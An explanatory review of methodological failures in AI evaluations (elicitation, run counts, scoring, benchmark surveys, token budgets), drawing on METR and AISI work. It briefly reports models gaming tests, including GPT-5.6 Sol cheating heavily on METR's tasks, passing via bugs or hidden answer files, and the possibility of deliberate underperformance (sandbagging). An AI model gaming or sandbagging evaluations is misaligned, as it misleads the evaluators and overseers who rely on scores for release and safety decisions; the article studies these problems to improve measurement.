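# Methodological failures in AI evaluations: elicitation, sample size and scoring

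## What does an AI evaluation claim, and where can its method fail?

An AI evaluation runs an AI model on set tasks or situations and scores what it does. In some evaluations, the model answers a fixed list of questions and a program compares the answers with a key. In others, which researchers call agentic, the model gets a computer and a job, such as repairing software, and the score depends on what it achieves. *Methodological Challenges in Agentic Evaluations of AI Systems*, a 2025 workshop paper, describes agentic evaluations as increasingly common and notes that nobody had yet examined their methods systematically.

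Jo and Wilson (2025) point out in *Position* that the resulting scores are inferences. Readers often treat them as direct measurements of the model instead. Anyone who takes a score of 60% on a mathematics test as a measure of mathematical ability is making assumptions about the questions, the conditions under which the model answered them, and the marking. If those assumptions are wrong, the conclusion can be wrong too, and a reader can't tell from the score alone.

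Many of the errors are mundane. Evaluators fail to elicit what the model can do, run too few tasks to support their claim, or trust a scorer without measuring its error rate. Shared standards for avoiding these errors are recent. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, draft guidance that the US standards agency NIST opened for comment in January 2026, says that consistent practices "are only beginning to emerge".

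### One evaluation from start to finish

In November 2025 METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI agents can do, evaluated OpenAI's coding model GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. METR wanted to know whether this model, or anything OpenAI was likely to build in the following six months, could speed up AI research more than tenfold or keep itself running outside human control. Newer models have long since surpassed it, but METR's account is detailed enough to follow at every step.

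**Choosing the tasks.** Nobody can test those outcomes directly, so METR used 170 software tasks as a stand-in. For each task, it had an estimate of how long a skilled person would need, mostly from contractors who had done the work. The tasks can lack construct validity, which is the degree to which a test measures what its users say it measures. *What Did We Actually Measure?* (Batalis, 2026) gives the example of naming the capital of Laos unaided, which is harder than picking it from London, Paris, Rome and Vientiane and gives different evidence about what a person knows. METR's tasks have a similar gap, since agents that could finish hour-long coding tasks in the suite also made catastrophic errors when they had to stock a vending machine.

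**Setting up the model.** A language model on its own only produces text. To let it work on a computer, evaluators use a scaffold, which is software that gives it tools and lets it take repeated steps. They also set a token budget, which caps how much text it may read and write in one attempt. These choices are part of elicitation, the work of drawing out a model's full ability through prompts, tools, scaffolds, computing budget or further training. METR allowed 32 million tokens per attempt and saw only modest gains beyond 5 million. It estimated that the model could complete tasks 2 hours 42 minutes long half the time with METR's usual scaffold, but only tasks under an hour long with OpenAI's own Codex scaffold. The task sets differed somewhat, so the comparison is rough, but an evaluator who had tried only Codex would have reported a task length well under half of METR's higher figure.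 The elicitation gap is the difference between the score an evaluator obtains and the score better elicitation would have obtained.

Each attempt at a task is called a run, and its record is called a transcript. The same model can pass a task on one run and fail it on the next. NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026), guidance from a network of government AI institutes, warns that outputs vary even when the evaluator sets the randomness setting to zero, for instance because of how a provider batches requests. The sample therefore needs enough runs per task to estimate the success rate on that task reliably. It also needs enough tasks to indicate how the model would do on others like them.

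**Scoring the runs.** A program, a person or an LLM judge (a language model that scores another model's output) decides which runs succeeded. Models sometimes pass by exploiting a bug or breaking the rules of the task. METR counts such runs as failures. Counting them as successes would have raised its estimate for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max from 2 hours 42 minutes to 3 hours 50 minutes, which is not enough to change its conclusion.

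Seven months later, the same choice outweighed every other factor when METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated more than any public model it had run on that scaffold. The estimate was about 11.3 hours with cheating scored as failure and over 270 hours with cheating scored as success. Excluding the cheating runs gave 71 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* noted that 11.3 hours would put the model roughly level with the older Claude Opus 4.6. METR did not regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement.

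**Averaging the scores.** METR fits a curve to the results, on which the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. In one common form,

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where t is the time a person needs for the task, β sets how steeply success declines, and h is the "50% time horizon", the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, h was the 2 hours 42 minutes already mentioned, with a 95% interval from 75 minutes to 5 hours 50. A demand for more reliability gives a much lower number: the model's 80% horizon was only about 30 minutes. Broken tasks can also drag the average down. When METR read the transcripts of failed runs it found some spurious failures, meaning failures whose cause is easily fixed and has nothing to do with ability, such as a task that presupposed tools the agent lacked. Dropping seven such tasks raised the estimate to 3 hours 28 minutes.

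**Stating a conclusion.** METR extrapolated past growth to a worst case of 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026, judged that most reasonable extrapolations stayed under 20 hours, and concluded that the risk was low. Each step in that argument is further from the data than the one before. It is also hard to tell whether the forecast held, because the strict count for GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 is below the projected worst case, the lenient count is about twenty times above it, and METR had revised its task suite in between.

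Evaluators can guard against overreach by writing down their claim before arguing for it. *Measurement to Meaning* (2025) asks them to state the claim and say whether it is about a criterion, roughly a directly observable outcome, or a construct, an abstract quality like reasoning ability. On this view, the same benchmark can be valid for one claim and useless for another. METR (2026) did something similar with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. It specified that it was addressing two claims about the pace of research at Anthropic and had not tried to assess the model's alignment.

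### What a model can do and what it tends to do

Evaluators distinguish capability from propensity. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) informally describes capabilities as what a system can do and propensities as what it tends to do. For example, an evaluator might test whether a model can write working attack code, which is a capability, or whether it will deceive a user when a lie would finish the job sooner, which is a propensity.

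Capability and propensity are hard to separate in practice. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) draws on a philosophical definition under which a system has a capability if it would reliably succeed "if it 'tried'". The condition matters because a model that refuses to answer chemistry questions scores zero on a chemistry test, and that score reflects its safety training. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) gives the example of a system that has strong communication skills but little tendency to manipulate, and so will do worse at persuasion tasks than its skills suggest. In its experiments, differences in traits such as risk aversion predicted differences in task performance between systems of similar capability. A propensity to cheat likewise spoiled a capability test of GPT-5.6 Sol.

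Good elicitation also differs between capability and propensity evaluations. An evaluator testing for a capability can push the model as hard as they like, because a success under pressure still shows that the model has the capability, but pushing during a propensity test can create the behaviour being tested for. METR thinks that the rate at which models cheat depends partly on the prompts in the scaffold and the wording of the tasks, so a measured cheating rate describes a model in a particular set-up. Official guidance has so far concentrated on capability; the NAAIMES document excludes propensity evaluations from its scope.

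### One success and many failures

An existence claim is that a model can do something, or sometimes does. An upper-bound claim is that it cannot, or that it does so no more often than a stated rate. The two need very different evidence. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, argue that completing a task proves a model has the ability, but failing does not rule out success with other prompts, tools or training. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) calls this a commonplace by now, and adds that a claim of inability is only as strong as the effort made to elicit the ability.

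Effort is only part of it. Suppose that with the best elicitation a model would succeed at some dangerous task in a fraction p of runs. The evaluator's weaker set-up preserves a fraction e of those successes, and the scorer registers a fraction s of the successes that occur. If the runs are independent, the chance of recording no success at all in n runs is

(1 − p·e·s)^n

If a model could succeed one time in five (p = 0.2), the set-up preserves a quarter of its successes (e = 0.25), and the scorer catches four in five of those (s = 0.8), the chance of recording a success on each run is the product of the three terms, or 4%. The chance of recording no successes in 20 runs is then 0.96^20, or about 44%. With perfect elicitation and scoring, it would be about 1%. These figures are invented, but they show why twenty failures in a row may be very weak evidence that a model can't do a task, and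 why adding runs without improving elicitation or scoring is inefficient.

The main way an existence claim can fail is that the success was not genuine. If a model copied its solution from a hidden answer file, the result does not show that the model can solve the problem.

Upper-bound claims also fail when a test has too few hard tasks. METR (2026) ran Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks to find a quick upper bound, but could not get one and said it would need more hard tasks. METR had earlier checked for this problem with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max by scoring a hypothetical agent that matched the best real agent's result on each task. This composite reached about 10 hours, so the suite could measure more ability than the model showed, although METR warned that picking the luckiest agent on each task biases the figure upward. By November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities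 are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) described such capabilities as "getting harder to measure".

Evaluators now word their findings in ways that reflect this asymmetry. METR (2026) said it believed Claude Mythos 5.2 was a substantial step above an earlier model on tasks with verifiable results. It wrote "We are uncertain, but think it's unlikely" about whether the model could fully automate AI research.

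Barnett and Thiergart go further, arguing that current methods cannot establish upper bounds on a model's abilities because no principled test shows when elicitation is complete. This seems too strong as a general rule. By their own account, ruling out misuse requires finding only what human attackers could get out of the model. A bound relative to a stated level of skill and effort is therefore meaningful, though they doubt that current evaluations achieve it. Models that act on their own are a harder case because they might use abilities that no human had managed to elicit, or deliberately underperform during the test (sandbagging).

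### The assumptions behind a safety claim

Much safety reasoning runs from "we could not make the model do this" to "the model is safe in this respect". In *Declare and Justify* (2024), Barnett and Thiergart ask developers to state and defend the assumptions in between. For a model that already exists there are three:

- The evaluators have thought of all the important ways in which the model could cause harm.
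- The test tasks are good proxies for the real activities, so that a model that fails the tasks would fail at the harm as well.
- Elicitation was adequate.

Forecasts about future models also typically rely on precursor capabilities, milder abilities that are supposed to appear before the dangerous ones. These precursors must exist, be measurable, and appear early enough for someone to act. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024) divides the coverage requirement differently, into a complete list of relevant capabilities and a complete set of tests for them. The set of tests can be incomplete only if failure on the existing tests reliably predicts failure on the missing ones.

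An evaluator who has the right threats, good proxies and excellent elicitation can still miss an ability by running each task only once, or by using a scorer that rejects correct answers in an unexpected format. A claim of inability therefore also assumes that the sample of runs was large enough to show a success at the rate that matters, and that the scorer would have counted that success.

METR's report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max comes close to what *Declare and Justify* recommends. It lists the key assumptions in a table beside OpenAI's assurances, including that nobody had artificially suppressed relevant capabilities and that OpenAI had shared any technique known to improve performance drastically. METR (2025) had sent Anthropic a similar checklist when reviewing the company's sabotage risk report. But METR says it did not verify OpenAI's statements, so the justification for the assumptions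 rests largely on the developer's word.

### Three meanings of "calibration"

Calibration generally means checking an instrument against cases whose true value is known and correcting for the errors. Writers on AI evaluation use the word for three different things.

Calibrating an LLM judge means comparing its scores with human scores. NAAIMES tells evaluators to do this on a representative sample of outputs. The comparison shows how often the judge errs and in which direction.

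Calibrating a whole test means running it on a model or person whose ability the evaluator already knows and checking whether the result matches that ability. Even when a judge agrees perfectly with human markers, the test can understate ability because the scaffold was poor. As a modest check of this kind, NAAIMES recommends comparing early results with scores published by the developer or others and investigating any large discrepancy. This can reveal, for example, that a provider is serving a degraded version of the model.

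About 95 of every 100 calibrated 95% intervals contain the true value, but calibration depends on what "the true value" refers to. METR (2026) explained that its intervals describe how much an estimate might change with an entirely new set of tasks. When it revised its tasks and infrastructure together, its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, and its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. Resampling the tasks cannot account for a change of infrastructure, so an interval can be calibrated for variation in tasks and still omit a real source of error.

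### Who relies on the results

Developers use evaluations to decide which models to release and with which safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 classes the model as able to help with known chemical and biological weapons but not with novel ones, partly because it still showed several weaknesses that Anthropic had considered disqualifying in an earlier model. The choice of safeguards rests on the judgement about novel weapons, which is an upper-bound claim. Government institutes also run tests, and regulators have begun to set requirements for how tests are done. NAAIMES notes that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires evaluations to show internal validity (the result is not an artefact of the set-up), external validity (it carries over to real conditions) and reproducibility. Huo (2026) reported in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model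 is safe* that Anthropic and OpenAI were expanding their use of outside evaluators, amid doubts about the science and the evaluators' independence.

An evaluation that understates a dangerous ability can lead a developer to release a model with protections built for a weaker one. Overstating the ability can lead the developer to withhold a useful model or add filters that block legitimate work. For Opus 5.5, Anthropic chose a temporarily wider safety margin against jailbreaks (attempts to talk a model out of its safeguards) while it was still working to reduce the number of harmless requests its filters blocked.

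## How common are these failures in published evaluations?

Most published evaluations leave out statistics, details of how the evaluator ran the model, or both. It is much less clear how often these omissions led to a wrong conclusion, because nearly all the surveys only recorded what papers reported. Only a few studies have rerun evaluations or reanalysed their results.

### Academic benchmarks

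The largest review of papers is *Measuring what Matters* by Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025). It covers 445 papers that each introduced or substantially revised a benchmark, meaning a fixed set of tasks and a scoring rule for comparing models. The team started from 46,114 articles at six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing, published between 2018 and 2024. A keyword search cut these to 2,189, and a small language model, GPT-4o mini, screened out all but 522. Twenty-nine experts then read the 522, kept 445, and answered a set list of questions about each one. They found that:

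- 16.0% of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.
- 78.2% defined the ability or behaviour they set out to measure. The reviewers judged nearly half of those definitions (47.8%) to be contested, which leaves about 41% of all the papers with a widely agreed definition.
- 12.3% chose their tasks purely by convenience, taking whatever dataset was at hand, and another 27.0% did so in part.
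- 53.4% offered some evidence that the benchmark measured what they said it did.

Bean and colleagues did not count over-claiming directly. The nearest figure is the 46.6% of papers that offered no evidence of validity, but a paper without that evidence does not necessarily over-claim. *Study identifies weaknesses in how AI systems are evaluated* (2025), the Oxford Internet Institute's press release about the review, gives the example of people concluding that a model has a doctor's expertise because it does well on multiple-choice questions from medical exams.

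A random 46 of the papers got a second review, and agreement between reviewers averaged 0.524 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. On a yes-or-no question, that would mean the two reviewers gave the same answer about 76% of the time. This much disagreement probably affects judgement calls, such as whether a definition is contested, more than it affects the 16% figure, because a statistical test is fairly easy to spot in a paper. The true share could also be double what the reviewers found, and the conclusion would be much the same.

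The bigger danger is reading too much into the 16%. According to the press release, the missing statistics mean that reported differences between models "could be due to chance rather than genuine improvement". That is possible for any one comparison, but *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, cautions that the figure does not make all reported differences noise. A gap of 20 percentage points on 1,000 independent questions is almost certainly real, even without a reported error bar, while a gap of 2 points on 200 questions could easily be due to chance. Bean and colleagues did not sort the papers by gap and sample size, so their count doesn't show how many of the papers that skipped statistical tests would have failed them.

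The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies release without peer review, so it provides little evidence about the private tests developers use to decide whether to release a model.

*BetterBench* (Reuel, Hardy and colleagues, 2024), an older study, examined fewer benchmarks in more depth. It scored 24 benchmarks, prioritizing commonly used ones, against 46 criteria drawn from the literature and from interviews with more than 20 policymakers, developers and researchers. At least two authors scored each benchmark separately and then agreed on a mark. For 14 of the 24, the creators had neither run the same model more than once nor reported the uncertainty or statistical significance of their results. Seventeen had no easy way to replicate the original results, and four more let users replicate only some of them.

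Reuel put the finding more strongly in a later talk, *How do we know what AI can (and can't) do?*, saying that "almost all benchmarks fail to distinguish between signal and noise". The count in *BetterBench* is 14 out of 24, or 58%. This is also lower than the 84% implied by Bean and colleagues, but the two figures are hard to compare because *BetterBench* covers mostly popular benchmarks, includes some unrelated to language models, and gives credit for repeated runs. Its overall scores also need some care because every criterion carries equal weight, so comments in the code count as much as a report of statistical significance.

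*Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, by Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, reviews about 110 publications from 2014 to 2024 that focus on the shortcomings of benchmarks. The researchers started from one well-known 2021 paper and followed its references and citations outward. They sorted the criticisms into nine overlapping groups, which range from poor documentation and noisy results to commercial incentives and gaming of benchmarks.

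This is a useful overview of what can go wrong, but it can't show how often any of it does, because it includes only critical papers. The 110 publications also aren't fully independent, since many of them cite each other. More than half date from 2023 or later, so the criticism has grown along with the number of benchmarks.

### Safety benchmarks and public leaderboards

Safety benchmarks have similar gaps. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reviewed 210 of them and found that 94% acknowledged uncertainty in some form, usually with a disclaimer. Some creators reported confidence intervals, and a few ran the test several times or varied the prompts, but the typical result was a single number with no range around it. In 79% of the benchmarks, the score was mainly or only a pass rate, which counts a mildly rude reply and a dangerous one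 as the same failure. Yu and colleagues describe their counts as indicative trends, not precise measurements.

Scoring failures are harder to survey. Bean and colleagues found that 17.1% of the papers they reviewed used an LLM judge for at least part of the scoring, but that figure doesn't measure how often the judges were wrong. Solanke (2026), in *AISafetyBenchExplorer*, catalogued 195 safety benchmarks and found that those using the same label, such as "accuracy" or "safety score", often used different judges and combined scores differently, so two models with the same safety score on different benchmarks may have passed quite different tests.

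*Benchmark of Benchmarks* (2026) examined 31 safety benchmarks and found that only 39% of their code repositories ran without modification. Anyone using the rest has to patch the code first, and two teams may patch it differently and get scores that aren't comparable.

In a much larger study, *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) gathered about 102,000 published results on 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks into one database. They then checked whether each entry included the minimum that an outsider would need to rerun the test. For ordinary benchmarks, this was only the temperature, which controls how random the model's output is, and the maximum output length. For agentic benchmarks, they also looked for the software that ran the test, the evaluation plan and the limits on each attempt.

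At least one of these fields was blank for 96.5% of the entries. The output limit was missing from 95.6%, and in the agentic entries the plan and the limits were missing every time. In 180 cases where developers and outsiders had both reported a result for the same model on the same benchmark, the outsiders had filled in 16.6% of the basic fields on average and the developers had filled in none.

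These percentages probably overstate the problem. The database draws on leaderboards, evaluation software and volunteers' contributions, so a blank field shows only that the setting is missing from the database. The evaluator may have recorded it elsewhere, such as in an appendix. But a reader who sees the score on a leaderboard still can't tell what limits the model worked under. For agents, the set-up can greatly affect performance, as METR's results for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max with two different scaffolds showed.

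Papers that introduce agentic benchmarks have the same weakness. *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* (2026), a small audit, scored twelve papers on how much they disclose about the set-up, settings, costs and failures of their tests. The eight papers on agents averaged 0.38 out of 1, while the four on older question-and-answer benchmarks averaged 0.66. None of the eight disclosed the cost of running the model, which would have given readers a rough idea of the effort behind the scores. One person did all the scoring in a single pass, so the exact averages don't mean much, but the gap between the two groups is wide.

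### Developers' reports on their own models

Developers publish their safety tests in documents called system cards or model reports. These matter more than academic papers for decisions about release, but researchers have studied them less. The most careful count covers tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) compares the spring 2025 reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro with *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a checklist of what such reports should contain. Newer models have since replaced all three.

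Together, the three reports at least partly met 16 of the 23 criteria, and fully met eight. Individual tests met fewer. The best-documented test in the o3 report at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria, compared with 11 of 23 for the best in the Claude report and 5 of 19 for the best in the Gemini report.

No report met any of the remaining seven criteria, even in part. These included a sufficiently detailed account of elicitation and a statement of what evidence would have changed the developer's conclusion. Without details of elicitation, a reader can't judge whether a low score reflects the model's limits or too little effort to draw out its abilities. Statistical reporting was also inconsistent. All three companies used a version of the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks models to troubleshoot laboratory work. Google DeepMind was the only one to give labelled confidence intervals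 for its results, but it left out the scores of human experts, which the other two included.

Three reports are a small sample, but Reed and colleagues chose them because they were among the most detailed available, so other developers at the time were probably doing worse. Two analysts coded most of the tests separately, and the companies could object before the assessment was final. Some gaps may be justified. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that developers withhold some chemical and biological results entirely because they are sensitive. Reed and colleagues allowed for this by giving credit when a developer cited security and an outside party vouched for the missing details.

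Other assessments are judgements rather than counts. Stein-Perlman (2025), in *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, argued that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic were under-eliciting their models and shared too little for outsiders to tell how badly. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, rated companies in its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) and credited Anthropic with "strong elicitation" in its tests of autonomous research and scheming. Reed and colleagues examined different tests, so this praise doesn't show that the earlier gaps have closed. But they also had the impression that reports were becoming more detailed, so their figures shouldn't be treated as a measure of current practice.

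### What happened when researchers checked the results

Researchers have re-examined a few published results. These are not a random sample, so we can't estimate a general failure rate from them, but they show how a conclusion can change.

The clearest reversal comes from the o3 report. OpenAI ran a version of the virology test in which the model picks one correct answer from a list, and o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59%, which suggested no progress. SecureBio, which created the test, later ran both models on the format it recommends, where the model must identify every correct answer. o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. Scores on the easier format had probably reached a ceiling that hid the improvement. OpenAI had also used an early version of the test with slightly different questions, so the format may not explain all of the change.

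The Gemini report lacked only a useful point of comparison. Google DeepMind had compared Gemini 2.5 Pro with earlier Gemini models, which showed that it was better but not whether it was capable enough to be a concern. When Reed and colleagues added published scores from human experts, the model scored higher than the experts on three tests and plausibly matched them on the other three. The comparison overstates the model's relative performance on the virology test, because the experts had taken the harder version.

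*Evaluation Cards* shows where different parties published scores for the same model and benchmark. Most of these model-benchmark pairings (98.2%) had only one source. Among the rest, 7.2% had scores that differed by more than the study's 5% threshold. In a narrower set of 181 cases where separate organisations had reported on the same metric, 94 (52%) differed by that much. The threshold does not account for chance, so some of these gaps may be ordinary variation between runs. Others may come from different settings, but so many settings are missing that it is often impossible to tell which score to believe.

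Rankings can be fragile even when nobody reruns a model. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026) audited its own ranking by drawing thousands of new sets of prompts from the original ones and ranking the models again each time. The bottom model stayed last in 99% of the draws, but the four in the middle kept their places in only 27% to 48%. Another reasonable analysis of the same data moved three models by one or two places. This is an extreme case, since one of the models had been tested on just three prompts, but it shows that a table can reliably identify the worst model even when its middle ranks are close to guesses.

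Small effects can also depend on which models are tested, even when a study collects many answers. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) ran six models on four existing safety benchmarks in four set-ups and collected about 60,000 scored answers. ReAct, a common scaffold in which the model alternates between reasoning and acting, appeared to lower scores by 0.8 percentage points. The researchers then excluded Claude Opus 4.6 because of a conflict with its role in the study's own apparatus. The effect shrank to 0.5 points and was no longer statistically significant, and neither was the effect of a set-up with several agents.

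## How much ability can weak elicitation hide?

Weak elicitation can hide most of what a model can do on some tasks and almost nothing on others. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, gives examples of both in *More compute, more capability* (2026). On cyber tasks, leading models' 80% time horizon rose from roughly 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens per task to about 14 hours with 50 million. On a set of medical questions, every model stopped improving within the budget evaluators normally allow.

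### What lowers a score

A poor prompt may leave unclear when a task is finished, or may lead the model to answer at once when planning first would have worked better. A model without tools has to work through in text what it could solve with a few lines of code. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* (2025) covers both problems and suggests generating several answers and choosing the best, or having copies of a model criticise each other. Obstacles in the test environment can also hide ability. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) gives the example of web tests in which pop-ups or CAPTCHAs stop every agent in the same way.

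A scaffold can work well for one model and lower another's score. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), METR ran five models on the same tasks using its old testing software, Vivaria, and AISI's Inspect. GPT-4o's 50% time horizon was 9.2 minutes on Vivaria and 6.0 on Inspect, and o3's was 94 minutes and 78. Both models' task scores were significantly higher on Vivaria, but those of the three Claude models were not. An evaluator who had checked Inspect only with Claude models would not have seen that it lowered o3's score.

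A small token budget stops a run before the model has finished. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* points out that if most failures are interruptions of this kind, a slightly more efficient model can score much higher than one of nearly equal ability. Allowing only one answer has a similar effect, because any mistake the model would have caught on a second look counts as a failure.

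Refusals matter most in tests of dangerous abilities, because a score lowered by refusals applies only to attackers who can't get round them. Fine-tuning, or further training of a finished model, can remove refusals and add skills such as using a web browser. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) put its typical cost at under 1% of the cost of the original training. An evaluator who skips fine-tuning therefore omits a method that many attackers could afford, if they have access to the model's weights (the files needed to run and modify it) or a fine-tuning service.

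### AISI's experiment with larger budgets

The most detailed evidence concerns token budgets and repeated answers. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, tested three generations of models each from Anthropic (Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6) and OpenAI (GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4). Newer models have since replaced all six. The team measured inference compute, the computing a model uses while it works on a task, in tokens.

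The six models attempted tasks from five benchmarks:

- TerminalBench, which sets jobs to do from a computer's command line
- SWE-Bench Pro, which sets software engineering problems
- FrontierMath, which contains very hard mathematics
- HealthBench, which contains medical conversations
- Humanity's Last Exam, which contains expert questions from many subjects.

The team added AISI's earlier results from two cybersecurity benchmarks. Ten models had attempted the first, a set of 71 capture-the-flag tasks in which the model has to break into a system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Five models had attempted the second, The Last Ones, which is a simulated 32-step attack on a company network.

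Each model had five runs per task in each condition. The budgets were 5 to 30 million tokens per run on the five main benchmarks, 50 million on the capture-the-flag tasks and up to 100 million on The Last Ones. When a run's history grew too long, the scaffold replaced the older part with a summary so the model could continue. On the five main benchmarks, models could submit up to 999 answers, but a run ended early if the model kept submitting the same answer.

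In the "no feedback" condition, the model received only confirmation that its answer had been saved. In the "oracle" condition, it received word of whether the answer was correct or, on HealthBench, how many points it had earned. The cybersecurity results came only from the oracle condition. In both conditions, a run succeeded if any of its answers was correct, and on HealthBench it received the score of its best answer.

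McFadyen and colleagues then compared scores at the typical published budget with scores at their own cap. When published budgets varied, they used the highest one as the starting point. The last column of the table below adjusts for how much they raised each budget.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Typical budget (tokens) | Cap in the study | Average gain in points | Gain per tenfold increase in budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
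| FrontierMath | 12 | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 ± 11.0 | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 100 | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 ± 10.4 | 6.3 |
| TerminalBench | 86 | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 ± 1.0 | 9.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 100 | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 ± 0.3 | 1.0 |
| HealthBench | 100 | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 ± 0.4 | 0.1 |

TerminalBench gained 1.3 points, but its budget rose by only about a third. Its gain per tenfold increase in budget is close to FrontierMath's. The starting budget matters a great deal because typical TerminalBench budgets range from about 1 million to 7.3 million tokens. In its own summary of this work, AISI started from 1 million instead and reported that raising the budget to 10 million improved performance on the two software benchmarks by about 25%. An evaluator who allows only 1 million tokens on TerminalBench therefore misses a lot of ability that a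 budget of 7 million would mostly capture.

McFadyen and colleagues average the gains across models but don't define the ± figures. They are probably standard deviations, which describe how much the gain varied between models. They can't be standard errors, which describe how precisely an average has been estimated. Scores in this study never fall as the budget grows, so no gain is negative, and the standard error of non-negative numbers can't be larger than their average. Yet the gain on FrontierMath without feedback was 11.4 ± 12.8. If the ± figures are standard deviations, some models gained far more than the average and others hardly anything. With only six models, the average gain is uncertain by about as much as the ± figure.

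The FrontierMath result is also based on only 12 problems. Each is worth 8.3 points, so a gain of 11.7 points means solving one or two more. The problems came from the benchmark's public set, which the newer models may have seen in training.

### Where scores stop rising

The team also checked whether scores were still rising at the token cap, counting a model as still improving if it gained at least 1 point per tenfold increase in tokens, or about 0.3 points over the last doubling. All ten models met that standard at 50 million tokens on the capture-the-flag tasks, and all six met it at 10 million on TerminalBench.

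On cyber tasks, larger token budgets have produced substantial gains. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* (2026), written with the security company Irregular, reported that models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget raised the success rate by roughly the same number of percentage points. AISI cautioned that it had too few runs to estimate the success rates precisely.

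On HealthBench, by contrast, all six models levelled off within the usual budget of 16,000 tokens. AISI suggests that extra compute helps most where an agent can check its own work, for example by running code or testing an exploit. This explanation fits most of the results, but it fits SWE-Bench Pro less well, perhaps because that benchmark's usual budget is already large.

The set-up can also produce a flat curve. Without feedback, at least 92% of runs on FrontierMath, HealthBench and SWE-Bench Pro ended because the model kept repeating an answer, so few runs reached the token limit. A scaffold that pushed the model towards new approaches might have raised scores with the same token budget. McFadyen and colleagues used one simple scaffold throughout and treat their results as a lower bound.

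Some limits do seem to lie in the model. *What is Missing from AI Post-Training AI* (2026) tracked how many tokens agents used while trying to improve other models through further training. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, about 90% of the improvement came in the first half of the budget, and the remaining 11 million or so tokens added 2.1 points. This result alone is compatible with AISI's finding, because a score that rises steadily with each doubling of the token budget also makes most of its gains early. Harder tasks provide stronger counter-evidence, because scores on them stopped rising. Agents that started with the wrong strategy used the extra tokens to refine it and did not find a better one.

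### Why a fixed budget can understate newer models more

Newer models can do longer tasks, and longer tasks need more tokens. AISI estimates that an agent needs thousands of tokens for what takes a person a minute, millions for an hour's work and billions for a week's. A cap of 2.5 million tokens therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, which lowers the scores of newer models but not of older ones that would have failed those tasks anyway. The Last Ones would take a human expert about 20 hours, and no model finished it with fewer than 30 million tokens. The relationship between human time and tokens varies a lot between tasks, and AISI has tested it only on cyber and software work.

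The task-level results in McFadyen and colleagues support the same conclusion. They counted a task as within a model's reach if the model solved it in at least two runs. Newer models had more tasks within reach on all six benchmarks in this analysis, and they solved those tasks more reliably on all but HealthBench. Token savings were less consistent. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models levelled off early, while the later ones generally kept improving.

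Weak elicitation can distort estimates of the pace of progress as well as scores. For models released over the past year, AISI found that the trend in cyber time horizons was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents can actually do* (2026) gives the doubling times as 40 to 50 days at the larger budget and 67 to 91 days at the smaller one. A government that relied on results from the smaller budget would expect a given level of ability months too late.

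The pattern is weaker in McFadyen and colleagues' data. Newer models clearly gained more from each increase in budget on the capture-the-flag tasks, FrontierMath and TerminalBench, but there was little sign of this on the other three benchmarks. Allowing only one answer may even have the reverse effect and understate older models more. On Humanity's Last Exam and TerminalBench, newer models tended to gain less from resubmitting, probably because they got more tasks right the first time. With six models per benchmark, this is only suggestive.

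Higher token use also doesn't mean that newer models are wasteful. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* (2026) separates two reasons for rising costs. Models may be spending more relative to what a person would charge for the same task, which makes them less economical. They may also be taking on bigger tasks, which doesn't make them less economical because a person would charge more for those tasks too.

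### Earlier estimates, and what has changed

Davidson and colleagues produced the best-known estimate of how much elicitation can add. They reviewed published results on five kinds of improvement made after a model's main training: tools, prompting, scaffolds, choosing among several answers, and generating better data. To compare them, they calculated each one's "compute-equivalent gain", which is how much more training compute would have produced the same improvement. Most of the gains were more than fivefold, and some were more than twentyfold.

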